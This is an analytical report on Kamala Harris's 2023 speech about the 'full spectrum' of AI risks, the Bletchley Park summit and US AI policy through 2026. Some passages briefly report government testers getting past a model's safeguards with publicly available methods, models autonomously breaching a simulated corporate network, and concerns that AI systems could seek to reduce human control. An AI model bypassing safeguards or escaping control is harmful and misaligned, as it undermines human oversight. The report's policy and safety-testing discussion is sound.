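In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues found that 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes made without their consent. The true share could be higher, because people may not know that such images of them exist or may not want to report them. In Harris's example, a partner also uses the images as a threat, which is a new way to commit a long-standing form of abuse.

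In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a similar mistake. Both men are Black, and their cases support Harris's point about bias. But her phrase "wrongfully imprisoned" may suggest a conviction and a long sentence, and the best-known victims went free before any trial. In 2024 Detroit agreed to stop its police from arresting people based on a face match alone, so this harm was at least partly correctable.

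The evidence is weakest for disinformation, although Harris made her largest claim about it. Bales judged in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results so far. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content across the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year and found no intention to deceive in half of them. These studies do not rule out slower damage, for example to people's willingness to believe genuine recordings.

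Campaigns used far more AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab (November 2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...*, reported that the $187 million was over 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024. The ratio exaggerates the change somewhat because the 2024 amount it implies is so small, less than about $63,000. Many of the ads used AI only in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune (October 2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...*, reported that more than 70 per cent of 220 videos made at least partly with AI did not disclose it.

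AI can also mislead voters unintentionally. In a test of seven chatbots, 14 per cent of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, November 2026). These figures show that Harris was right to expect a flood of artificial political material, but not that it changed an election result, let alone endangered the existence of American democracy.

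One of the two dangers that Harris called a threat to humanity, cyberattacks using AI, had grown quickly. In February 2025 Bales could still describe the cyber abilities of language models as "rudimentary". *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, this is strong evidence that AI can carry out serious attacks. Harris's warning about the scale of cyberattacks was sound, but a break-in at one company is far less serious than a threat to humanity.

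### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Harris called present harms "additional threats", as if they were separate from the catastrophic risks at the other end of her spectrum. She could have connected the two by arguing that present harms make a catastrophe more likely. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued this, two of them the year before her speech.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that destroys humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until it cannot withstand a shock it would once have survived. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

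She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how this might happen. A small failure spreads from one system to others that depend on it. Feedback then makes it worse, as when governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. If the damage passes a critical threshold, a modest further shock can cause a sudden collapse.

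Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040, where fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue more modestly that some effects of existing AI act as what Ord calls existential risk factors. A risk factor may not destroy humanity by itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Rivalry over AI could similarly make governments less willing to cooperate and developers less careful about safety.

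Bales divides the argument into three claims that people can examine separately: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and the total will be large enough for an existential catastrophe. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the harms that each problem would do alone, and *H* is the harm they do together, the second claim is that

*H* is much greater than *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ.

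The third claim does not follow from the second, because a country might recover from disinformation and unemployment even if they did ten times as much damage together as separately.

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of bad ones. That definition excludes gradual decline, but this is a choice about vocabulary and would not make a gradual collapse any less harmful. Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends with a triggering event, so she disagrees with Ord mainly about which causes deserve attention.

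The lack of a measurable threshold is a more serious problem. Kasirzadeh leaves others to set one, so it is hard to say how close any society is to collapse or what evidence would count against her hypothesis. Bales openly concentrates on how things might go wrong and sets aside ways AI could help, such as by improving defences against cyberattacks. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. So far, evidence from elections gives little sign that even disinformation, the strongest candidate among Harris's four examples, has done damage on the necessary scale.

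This argument would also have changed the reason for helping the people Harris described. If a wrongful arrest matters because it erodes trust in institutions and so makes collapse more likely, a government could neglect a victim whose case nobody hears about. Harris wanted governments to care about the victim himself. She could have used accumulative risk as a further reason to act on some present harms, particularly disinformation, but it is a poor basis for her main point.

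### Does concern about one danger reduce concern about others?

Many critics feared that warnings of extinction would distract people from present harms. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", Alex Hanna and Emily Bender named wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography among the real threats from AI, as Harris did a few months later. Unlike her, they dismissed the danger to humanity as imagined. *Nature* also told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. A reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asked why people could not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

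Swoboda and colleagues split the critics' distraction argument into separate claims: that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. They found little evidence for these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives have long been influential in other industries, usually by playing down risks. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

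One of these writers, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, so he had a stake in the answer. But the writers conceded there might be trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxic language from training data might help with present harms but do little about existential ones.

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

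In each experiment, some participants read five headlines about existential risks, with short introductions. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

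The table shows the effects of reading about existential risks. A low adjusted *p*-value means that chance alone is unlikely to explain an effect, after accounting for the many hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
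| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made participants somewhat more worried about existential risks, by about 7 per cent of the scale's range in the first experiment. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, which participants in the third experiment considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. Worry about immediate harms did fall by 0.42 in the second experiment, as the distraction argument predicts, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. That is reassuring,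 although the third experiment included no Britons and so could not retest the whole of the earlier population.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas governments have to divide limited money, engineers and summit time. Officials can therefore neglect a harm that the public still worries about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

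Harris's definition raises the opposite concern, that a broad idea of safety might draw attention away from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi report the effects of the existential headlines, so their findings do not answer this question. Biden's order is a little more informative, because it covered both kinds of harm and still set deadlines for a larger share of its security tasks than of its civil rights tasks. In that document, at least, breadth did not make the most dangerous models a low priority. The risk is greater at an agency with a fixed budget and many duties, because engineers who are testing for bias have less time to test whether a model will resist human control.

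## At Bletchley Park: the American message and its reception

Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, spoke for the United States at Bletchley Park on 1 November, the day of Harris's speech at the embassy. Harris attended the summit on 2 November. Raimondo and Harris described AI risk differently.

### Raimondo on the first day

In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) kept close to the British agenda. According to the prepared text, the delegates had come to address the "unique dangers of the most advanced AI", which arose from misuse and from the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend". The second phrase is milder than "loss of control" because it also covers ordinary malfunctions, but Harris did not discuss loss of control in her speech at all.

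Raimondo also compared the diplomacy AI required with that required by nuclear weapons, recalling that in the nuclear age "superpowers came together to cooperate". Unlike the Statement on AI Risk, she did not compare the dangers of the two technologies or say that AI could end humanity.

Raimondo announced that the United States would create its own AI Safety Institute within NIST and form a partnership with the British one, which Sunak had announced six days earlier. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) treated her announcement as a sign of rivalry and quoted her as telling the summit that "we will compete as nations". Her prepared text mentions competition in order to argue for cooperation. It reads "Even as nations compete vigorously" and then appeals for global solutions to global problems. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023)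 quotes the same wording as the prepared text. Raimondo may have departed from her text, or Bloomberg may have caught only part of the sentence. She was sharing a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, so she more likely had China in mind as a competitor than Britain.

### Harris on the second day

Harris was the last leader to arrive at Bletchley Park, shortly before noon on 2 November. Green (2023) recorded in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* that she answered one shouted question by saying she thought the summit would make a difference, but did not respond to another about whether AI would "exterminate us". Her silence on the second question means little, since politicians ignore many shouted questions.

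Green also passed on a background note in which an unnamed White House official described Harris's plans for two sessions. In the first, she would emphasise that leaders must manage the full spectrum of AI risks, which the official listed as "threats to individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". Harris's own list the day before had started with threats to humanity as a whole, which the official left out. The official did not mention cyberattacks or bioweapons either.

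The proposals for that session matched the shorter list. Harris would ask other leaders to help people recognise genuine government material, to stop lenders, landlords and medical professionals from using discriminatory algorithms, and to coordinate on safety institutes. Only the last proposal was clearly connected to the most dangerous models.

Harris's office had already left threats to humanity out of the summary it circulated after the speech. Two such omissions in two days are good evidence that her staff were diluting the message, but weaker evidence about Harris herself, because the note describes what she planned to say. She did not speak while a journalist was in the room, and may have mentioned threats to humanity after the journalist left.

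Harris then talked to reporters for about 20 minutes. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, Harris (2023) said part of the American role had been "to require that there be some understanding and appreciation" of the full spectrum of risks. "Require" is much stronger than "I offer that", her phrase at the embassy. However, she could not require other governments to do anything, and she claimed only "some" understanding.

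She also explained her use of "existential" more openly than in the speech. She said that the "definition of an existential threat may differ depending on who is involved". Here she was contesting the word's meaning rather than just applying it to new cases. This was less misleading than her questions had been, because a listener could tell that she was changing the definition. She still gave no reason why harms that are existential only in this wider sense should have the same priority as extinction.

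A reporter asked whether the other leaders now saw the importance of the full spectrum. Harris replied that the American voice had been "significant" and turned to the role of civil society. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) partly supports her view that leaders had received the message well. Participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as risks from the most advanced models. But they also recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", and disagreed about which risks should come first. The summary does not list which countries held which view.

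### An "equal voice" for civil society

Harris told reporters that the United States had made it a priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table". According to ITPro Today, her office had helped get some critics of the industry invited, including the AI researcher Deb Raji. Britain set the agenda, so helping to get critics invited was a practical way to broaden the discussion.

"Equal" was an exaggeration. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil society organisations in town met at the British Library because they had not been invited to the summit. Many thought powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety. Frank described Harris's speech as arguably "a more diplomatic version" of their criticism.

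Harris also invited several research groups to a closed event at the embassy on the first day of the summit. This risked drawing away some of the outside voices her office had helped to bring in. Citing two sources, MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported in *US Vice President Harris calls for action* that some people at Bletchley Park might have to leave early as a result.

### Both kinds of risk in the Bletchley Declaration

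On the first day, the United States, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, which covers both ends of Harris's spectrum. On present harms, the governments recognised that "fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, appropriate human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, privacy" and related matters need attention, and called these issues "critically important". On the most advanced models, they wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want.

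The governments accepted part of the summit's warning, but the Declaration does not mention extinction. It calls for urgent work on both kinds of risk without ranking them.

There is little evidence that American pressure produced this balance. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) described a draft dated 16 October, which warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The drier phrase about alignment later replaced this more alarming passage. Milligan and Deutsch reported requests from the European Commission, which wanted the text to fit its own planned law and a process for international collaboration, but none from Washington. The Commission is an unlikely source of the change, since it raised concerns about loss of control over advanced systems.

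Fortune (2023) attributed the Declaration's breadth partly to a "flurry of lobbying" before the summit, but did not say who had lobbied for what. British officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. If they did, Harris's speech came a week too late to influence the text, though American diplomats could have asked for changes in private. The evidence is more specific for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the United States insisted on a statement there with no reference to existential risk.

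The first day's roundtables at Bletchley Park used the word "existential" in both of its senses. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects their conclusions. The group on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out for future ones. The group on AI in society concluded that known risks were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

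The second conclusion is very close to what Harris said in London the same day. But the group's chair, Marietje Schaake, had been telling reporters before the summit that AI was already causing problems, so she probably did not get the idea from Harris.

### The British government's welcome

Sunak received Harris at 10 Downing Street a few hours after her speech and told her that it had been "incredibly significant", according to the White House transcript. Such praise is expected of a host in front of the cameras, so his continued use of both descriptions of the danger is more telling. On the morning of 2 November he told reporters there was a case for believing that AI might pose risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, the same comparison that the Statement on AI Risk makes.

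That afternoon, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that participants had examined everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to misuse and losing control of AI completely. This resembles Harris's spectrum, but Sunak had described the British institute's work in much the same way on 26 October, so the resemblance is not evidence that she changed his mind. His example shows that a politician could accept her broad definition of safety and still tell the public that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear war.

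Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, disputed the criticism that it was ignoring near-term risks. According to Politico, he told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones.

Clifford was right that a risk can be both extreme and close. That is a reply to people who dismissed the summit's agenda as science fiction, but not to Harris, whose complaint was about harms that had already happened. A man whom police arrested by mistake in 2020, for example, was harmed whether a dangerous model arrives in 2024 or 2040.

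Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, connected the two kinds of risk more directly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, he called short-term harms "a preview of the long-term risks", since in both cases an AI system does something that people do not want. This explanation fits a faulty insurance algorithm quite well, but not sexual deepfakes, which come from software that does what an abusive user asks.

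Joe White, the British technology envoy, had defended the agenda as a way to avoid duplicating the work of the G7 and other forums. The G7 had published a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies on 30 October, and Harris planned to cite it at the summit as an example of American leadership. So the United States was already pursuing some of its broader aims outside the summit.

White's defence is weaker for countries outside those forums. Frank counted nine governments at Bletchley Park, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that belonged to none of the three main forums (the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Global Partnership on AI). If the summit left bias and disinformation to the existing forums, these governments would have little part in the discussion. This would have been a good argument for Harris's position, and she could have made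 it without calling any harm existential.

### Complaints about the timing

Some executives and lawmakers in Britain were less pleased and suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of the London company Builder.ai, told MacAskill and Coulter that the clash "undermines the core focus here". Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead.

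Sunak also had domestic reasons to want the attention. He was far behind in the polls and had to hold an election by January 2025. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress told Nover that Sunak needed the summit to "project success at home".

These critics objected mainly to when and where the Americans spoke, rather than to what they said about risk. But The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) attacked the speech itself, calling it "14 minutes of waffle" on what the magazine considered the most important issue facing humanity.

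Sunak rejected the idea that Biden and Harris had upstaged him, saying he was "really pleased" they had chosen that moment for the executive order and the speech. A source in the British technology department told MacAskill and Coulter that an American "policy blitz" during the summit was "not necessarily a bad thing", but that the department would "obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

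### Thanks from civil society and Congress

Harris's warmest support came from people who wanted governments to act on present harms. Nineteen organisations, including Access Now, Public Citizen and the two largest American teachers' unions, sent her a letter of thanks on 10 November (Tech Oversight Project, 2023). They praised her for "shifting public attention" to discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes, facial recognition and disinformation, and wanted Congress to respond with the same urgency. As evidence that AI was already undermining democracy, they cited deepfakes from Slovakia's election and a fake recording of the British opposition leader, Keir Starmer.

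The letter does not mention bioweapons, cyberattacks or the survival of humanity. In announcing it, the Tech Oversight Project contrasted Harris's concerns with "industry-led talking points" that hid what people were experiencing. Harris had asked governments to deal with present harms as well as catastrophic threats, but the organisations thanked her for moving attention from catastrophic threats to present harms. Her office's summaries, which left out the threat to humanity's survival, would have encouraged that interpretation.

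Two Democratic members of Congress, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Sara Jacobs, described the speech in terms closer to Vice President Harris's own. In a letter of 31 October, Markey and Jacobs (2023) had urged her to keep fundamental rights and democratic values central to the international discussion, in addition to reducing global security risks. The next day they praised her for "adopting an inclusive definition of AI safety" that covered the full range of harms, and agreed with her that legislation was urgent (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London*, 2023).

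Their letter probably did not influence the speech, because by 31 October American officials had already told journalists that Harris would urge the world to face the "full spectrum of risks" (Stickings, 2023, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*).

### How the summit looked to people who put extinction first

The policy paper *Taking control*, published shortly before the summit, described what people who prioritize extinction risk would consider an adequate result. The table compares its conditions with what governments did.

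| Condition for an "adequate" result | What happened at Bletchley Park |
|---|---|
| All attendees acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk | They acknowledged possible "catastrophic" harm but not extinction |
| They agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI | One roundtable said that restrictions or even a pause in some development might be suitable, but governments agreed no limit |
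| They agree in principle that developers must prove very advanced systems safe before building or deploying them | Participants discussed requiring proof of safety before deployment and left it to later summits |
| They make an international regime for frontier AI a priority | They planned further summits and a scientific report, but no regime |

The summit was insufficient by this standard. The most substantial agreement about dangerous models came on the second day, when governments and companies made a plan for testing new models before release. The United States, nine other countries and the European Union took part, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not. The plan gave governments a role in testing that companies had previously done alone, but it was voluntary, and *Taking control* rejects voluntary measures as a solution to extinction risk.

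American policy was far from what the paper's supporters wanted. The paper recommended a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 operations, except inside a single international institution. Biden's order required only a report, and only above 10^26 operations, 100 times the paper's limit. According to the leaked estimate, GPT-4's training had already used about 20 times that limit.

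It would be unfair to blame the result mainly on Harris. Neither she nor Raimondo publicly proposed a limit on scaling, but neither did Sunak, who had quoted the extinction warning and controlled the agenda. A summit that included China and companies with large investments in bigger models was never likely to agree to stop building them.

Not all specialists in extreme risk were disappointed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the text "an important step forward" in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He saw in it an international consensus that future systems could cause catastrophic harm, and welcomed its emphasis on developers' responsibility. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had signed the extinction warning, said before the summit that understanding and containing the risk from superintelligent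 AI was just as important as reducing near-term risks like bias, according to ITPro Today. Because he considered both equally important, he had little reason to object to Harris's full spectrum, though he would have had more reason to object to her staff's version, which left one of them out.

### A disagreement about risk or a contest for leadership?

The Americans may have acted as they did because they disagreed with the British about risk, or because they wanted to lead. Good evidence supports both explanations.

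The administration had emphasised civil rights and present harms since the Blueprint of October 2022, long before it could have been competing with a British summit. Harris had met civil rights leaders in July, and her office openly rejected an "overriding focus" on catastrophe. Even so, the two governments differed more over emphasis than over facts. The United States agreed to the Declaration and joined the testing plan, and Raimondo described the dangers in nearly the same terms as her hosts.

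The Americans were also quite open about wanting to lead. On 26 October, the day of Sunak's own speech on AI, Allen (2023) announced in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* that Harris's trip would advance the administration's "global leadership". According to the background note that Bilbassy-Charters circulated before Harris's speech, she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American domestic policy as a model for the world. Her aides told Politico that they wanted the American approach to be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. Bloomberg reported that she spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the result.

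The United States could expect attention at the summit. According to Bloomberg, British AI companies had attracted $4.4 billion of investment the previous year, less than a tenth of the American figure. Sunak had also asked for Biden's backing before hosting the event.

Officials on both sides denied any conflict. A British official told Bloomberg that the United States had informed Britain months earlier of its plan for a safety institute, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said that the two governments had worked very closely on the summit and the new policies. Their later cooperation supports their denial, since in 2024 Raimondo signed the formal partnership she had promised at Bletchley Park (Raimondo, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*).

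But the British official's claim covers only the institute. It does not establish that the British government had agreed to a rival speech on the opening day, or to an embassy event that might draw attendees away from Bletchley Park, and the technology department's comment suggests that the event, at least, was unwelcome. Both governments also had an obvious interest in appearing united. And a government can warn an ally of its plans and still hope to outshine it.

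Rivalry explains the time and place of the speech better than its content. If Harris had wanted only to outdo Sunak, she could have presented the United States as the leader on catastrophic risk. Most of the leading companies were American, and Biden had just imposed reporting duties on developers, a step Britain could not match. She mentioned those duties but spent more of her speech on a lost healthcare plan, an abusive partner and a wrongful arrest, as her earlier work on AI would suggest. But she could have waited a day and made her argument to the leaders in person if she had wanted only to change the summit's view of risk.

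## What became of both halves of the agenda, November 2023 to December 2026

In 2024, the Biden administration worked on both ends of Harris's spectrum by testing dangerous models and setting rules for federal algorithms that affect people's rights. Donald Trump ended or rewrote most of this work in 2025. By the end of 2026, his administration had resumed some of the work on dangerous models but not the work on discrimination.

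### A safety institute with a wide mandate and little money

The AI Safety Institute that Raimondo and Harris announced during the summit had a mandate about as broad as Harris's definition of safety. According to the White House fact sheet of 1 November 2023, it would develop ways to evaluate and reduce "dangerous capabilities" in AI models. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI-made content, protecting privacy and reducing "harmful algorithmic discrimination". As part of NIST, it had no power to make rules or fine companies.

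Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute in its first budget year. The British government had started its own institute with £100 million. Biden asked for nearly $50 million for the following year, but left office before Congress settled that year's budget. An institute this small could not do everything in its mandate, so its choices are good evidence of its priorities.

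In April 2024 Raimondo made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. A year earlier Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. His appointment put someone who took loss of control very seriously in charge of testing, though it did not commit the government to his estimate.

The institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer.

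The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The testers measured how well each model handled biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and in most cases succeeded with methods anyone could find online. Neither published report covered discrimination.

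The institute's mandate covered both halves of the spectrum, but it began with dangerous models. In its case, at least, the broad definition of safety did not crowd out that work.

### The reporting duty never became permanent

The Department of Commerce first used questionnaires to apply the reporting requirement. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report information about them, including safety test results. The Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so the public did not learn what the companies reported.

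In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly handles export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting duty permanent. Companies would have had to report every quarter on large training runs and computing clusters, including those they planned for the next six months. The bureau kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations but raised the connection speed at which a cluster counted from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some owners. It had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, and the duty lasted only about a year.

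### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the national security memorandum that his order had promised. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for testing. The institute would lead voluntary tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act without human direction. The Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests on cyberattacks.

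The memorandum also told the institute to test for risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including discrimination and bias, but only "as appropriate". The security tests had numbers and dates. Within 180 days the institute had to seek tests of at least two frontier models, covering four abilities:

- helping with offensive cyber operations
- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons
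- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automating the development of other models with these abilities

The third and fourth abilities bear on loss of control. The institute had no similar obligation to test a set number of models for discrimination by a set date. Its guidance for developers did have to address present harms, including "societal risks" such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. The institute's instructions therefore covered Harris's full spectrum, but with a clear order of priority that she had not given in London.

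These instructions came so late in Biden's term that the deadlines for testing two models, 22 April 2025, and for the institute's first annual report to the president, 21 July, fell after it ended. The institute also had little leverage over developers. If it found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

The memorandum was mainly concerned with protecting the United States. Biden warned that misuse of AI could threaten American national security, but also that it could strengthen authoritarian governments, undermine democratic institutions and facilitate human rights abuses worldwide. These wider harms are close to the threat to democracy that Harris had described. A framework published alongside the memorandum addressed one danger to humanity more directly. It forbade agencies to use AI to remove human involvement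 from decisions critical to using nuclear weapons. American diplomats had dropped a similar passage from the military declaration in 2023.

### Stronger rules for federal algorithms

On the rights side, the most important measure was OMB's guidance on federal use of AI, which was published in draft during the summit and in final form, as memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. It classed an AI system as rights-impacting if an agency relied mainly on it for decisions with significant effects on someone's civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to public services. A system was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. For example, a program that screens tenants is rights-impacting, and one that controls a dam is safety-impacting.

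Agencies had to assess the likely effects of any system in either category, test it in realistic conditions, have someone independent evaluate it, monitor it, train its operators and tell the public about it. For rights-impacting systems they also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, consult the groups affected, notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to appeal to a human. People could opt out where practicable.

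An agency had to stop using any system that did not meet these standards by 1 December 2024, unless the agency had an extension or its chief AI officer granted a waiver. Under Biden, no company faced a comparable order to stop training or releasing a dangerous model. His administration's strictest AI rule therefore protected people from present harms, but it applied only to the government.

Harris presented the guidance to reporters. As an example, she said veterans' hospitals would have to show that an AI system used to diagnose patients did not produce racially biased results. She also said she wanted American policy on this subject to serve as a model for other countries, as her office had said before the London speech.

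In a first count that December, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and placed 227 of them in one or both categories. The guidance did not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems. It also did not cover local police, such as the Detroit officers who arrested Robert Williams.

### Old laws applied to new software

Several agencies acted on harms much like the four in Harris's speech. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. It found that the company's system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, more often in areas with large Black or Asian populations. In February 2024 federal health officials told private insurers in Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, that they could not deny care based on an algorithm that ignored the patient's circumstances.

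That month the Federal Communications Commission also ruled that a law against robocalls covered AI-generated voices. Weeks earlier, a caller using an AI imitation of Biden's voice had told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. On wrongful arrests, the Justice Department in December 2024 published the report on AI in criminal justice that the order had required. The report recommended safeguards but did not impose them.

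The first three measures rested on laws that Congress had passed before ChatGPT. They support the view that agencies could do more about present harms than the weak wording of the order's civil rights sections suggested. But a new administration can also stop applying an old law in this way without asking Congress.

By then Harris was speaking about AI differently. When she accepted the Democratic nomination for president in August 2024, she promised that the United States would lead the world on space and AI and that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century. At a fundraiser in September, she said her administration would encourage AI and digital assets while protecting consumers and investors, repeating her earlier argument against a "false choice" between protection and innovation. She did not mention a threat to humanity in either speech, though a nomination speech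 has room for only a sentence or two on technology.

### What Trump ended, kept and rewrote in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The revocation did not automatically undo everything agencies had done under it. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise its guidance on federal use of AI. The order's stated aim was to sustain American dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", which covered AI's benefits to humanity but not its possible dangers.

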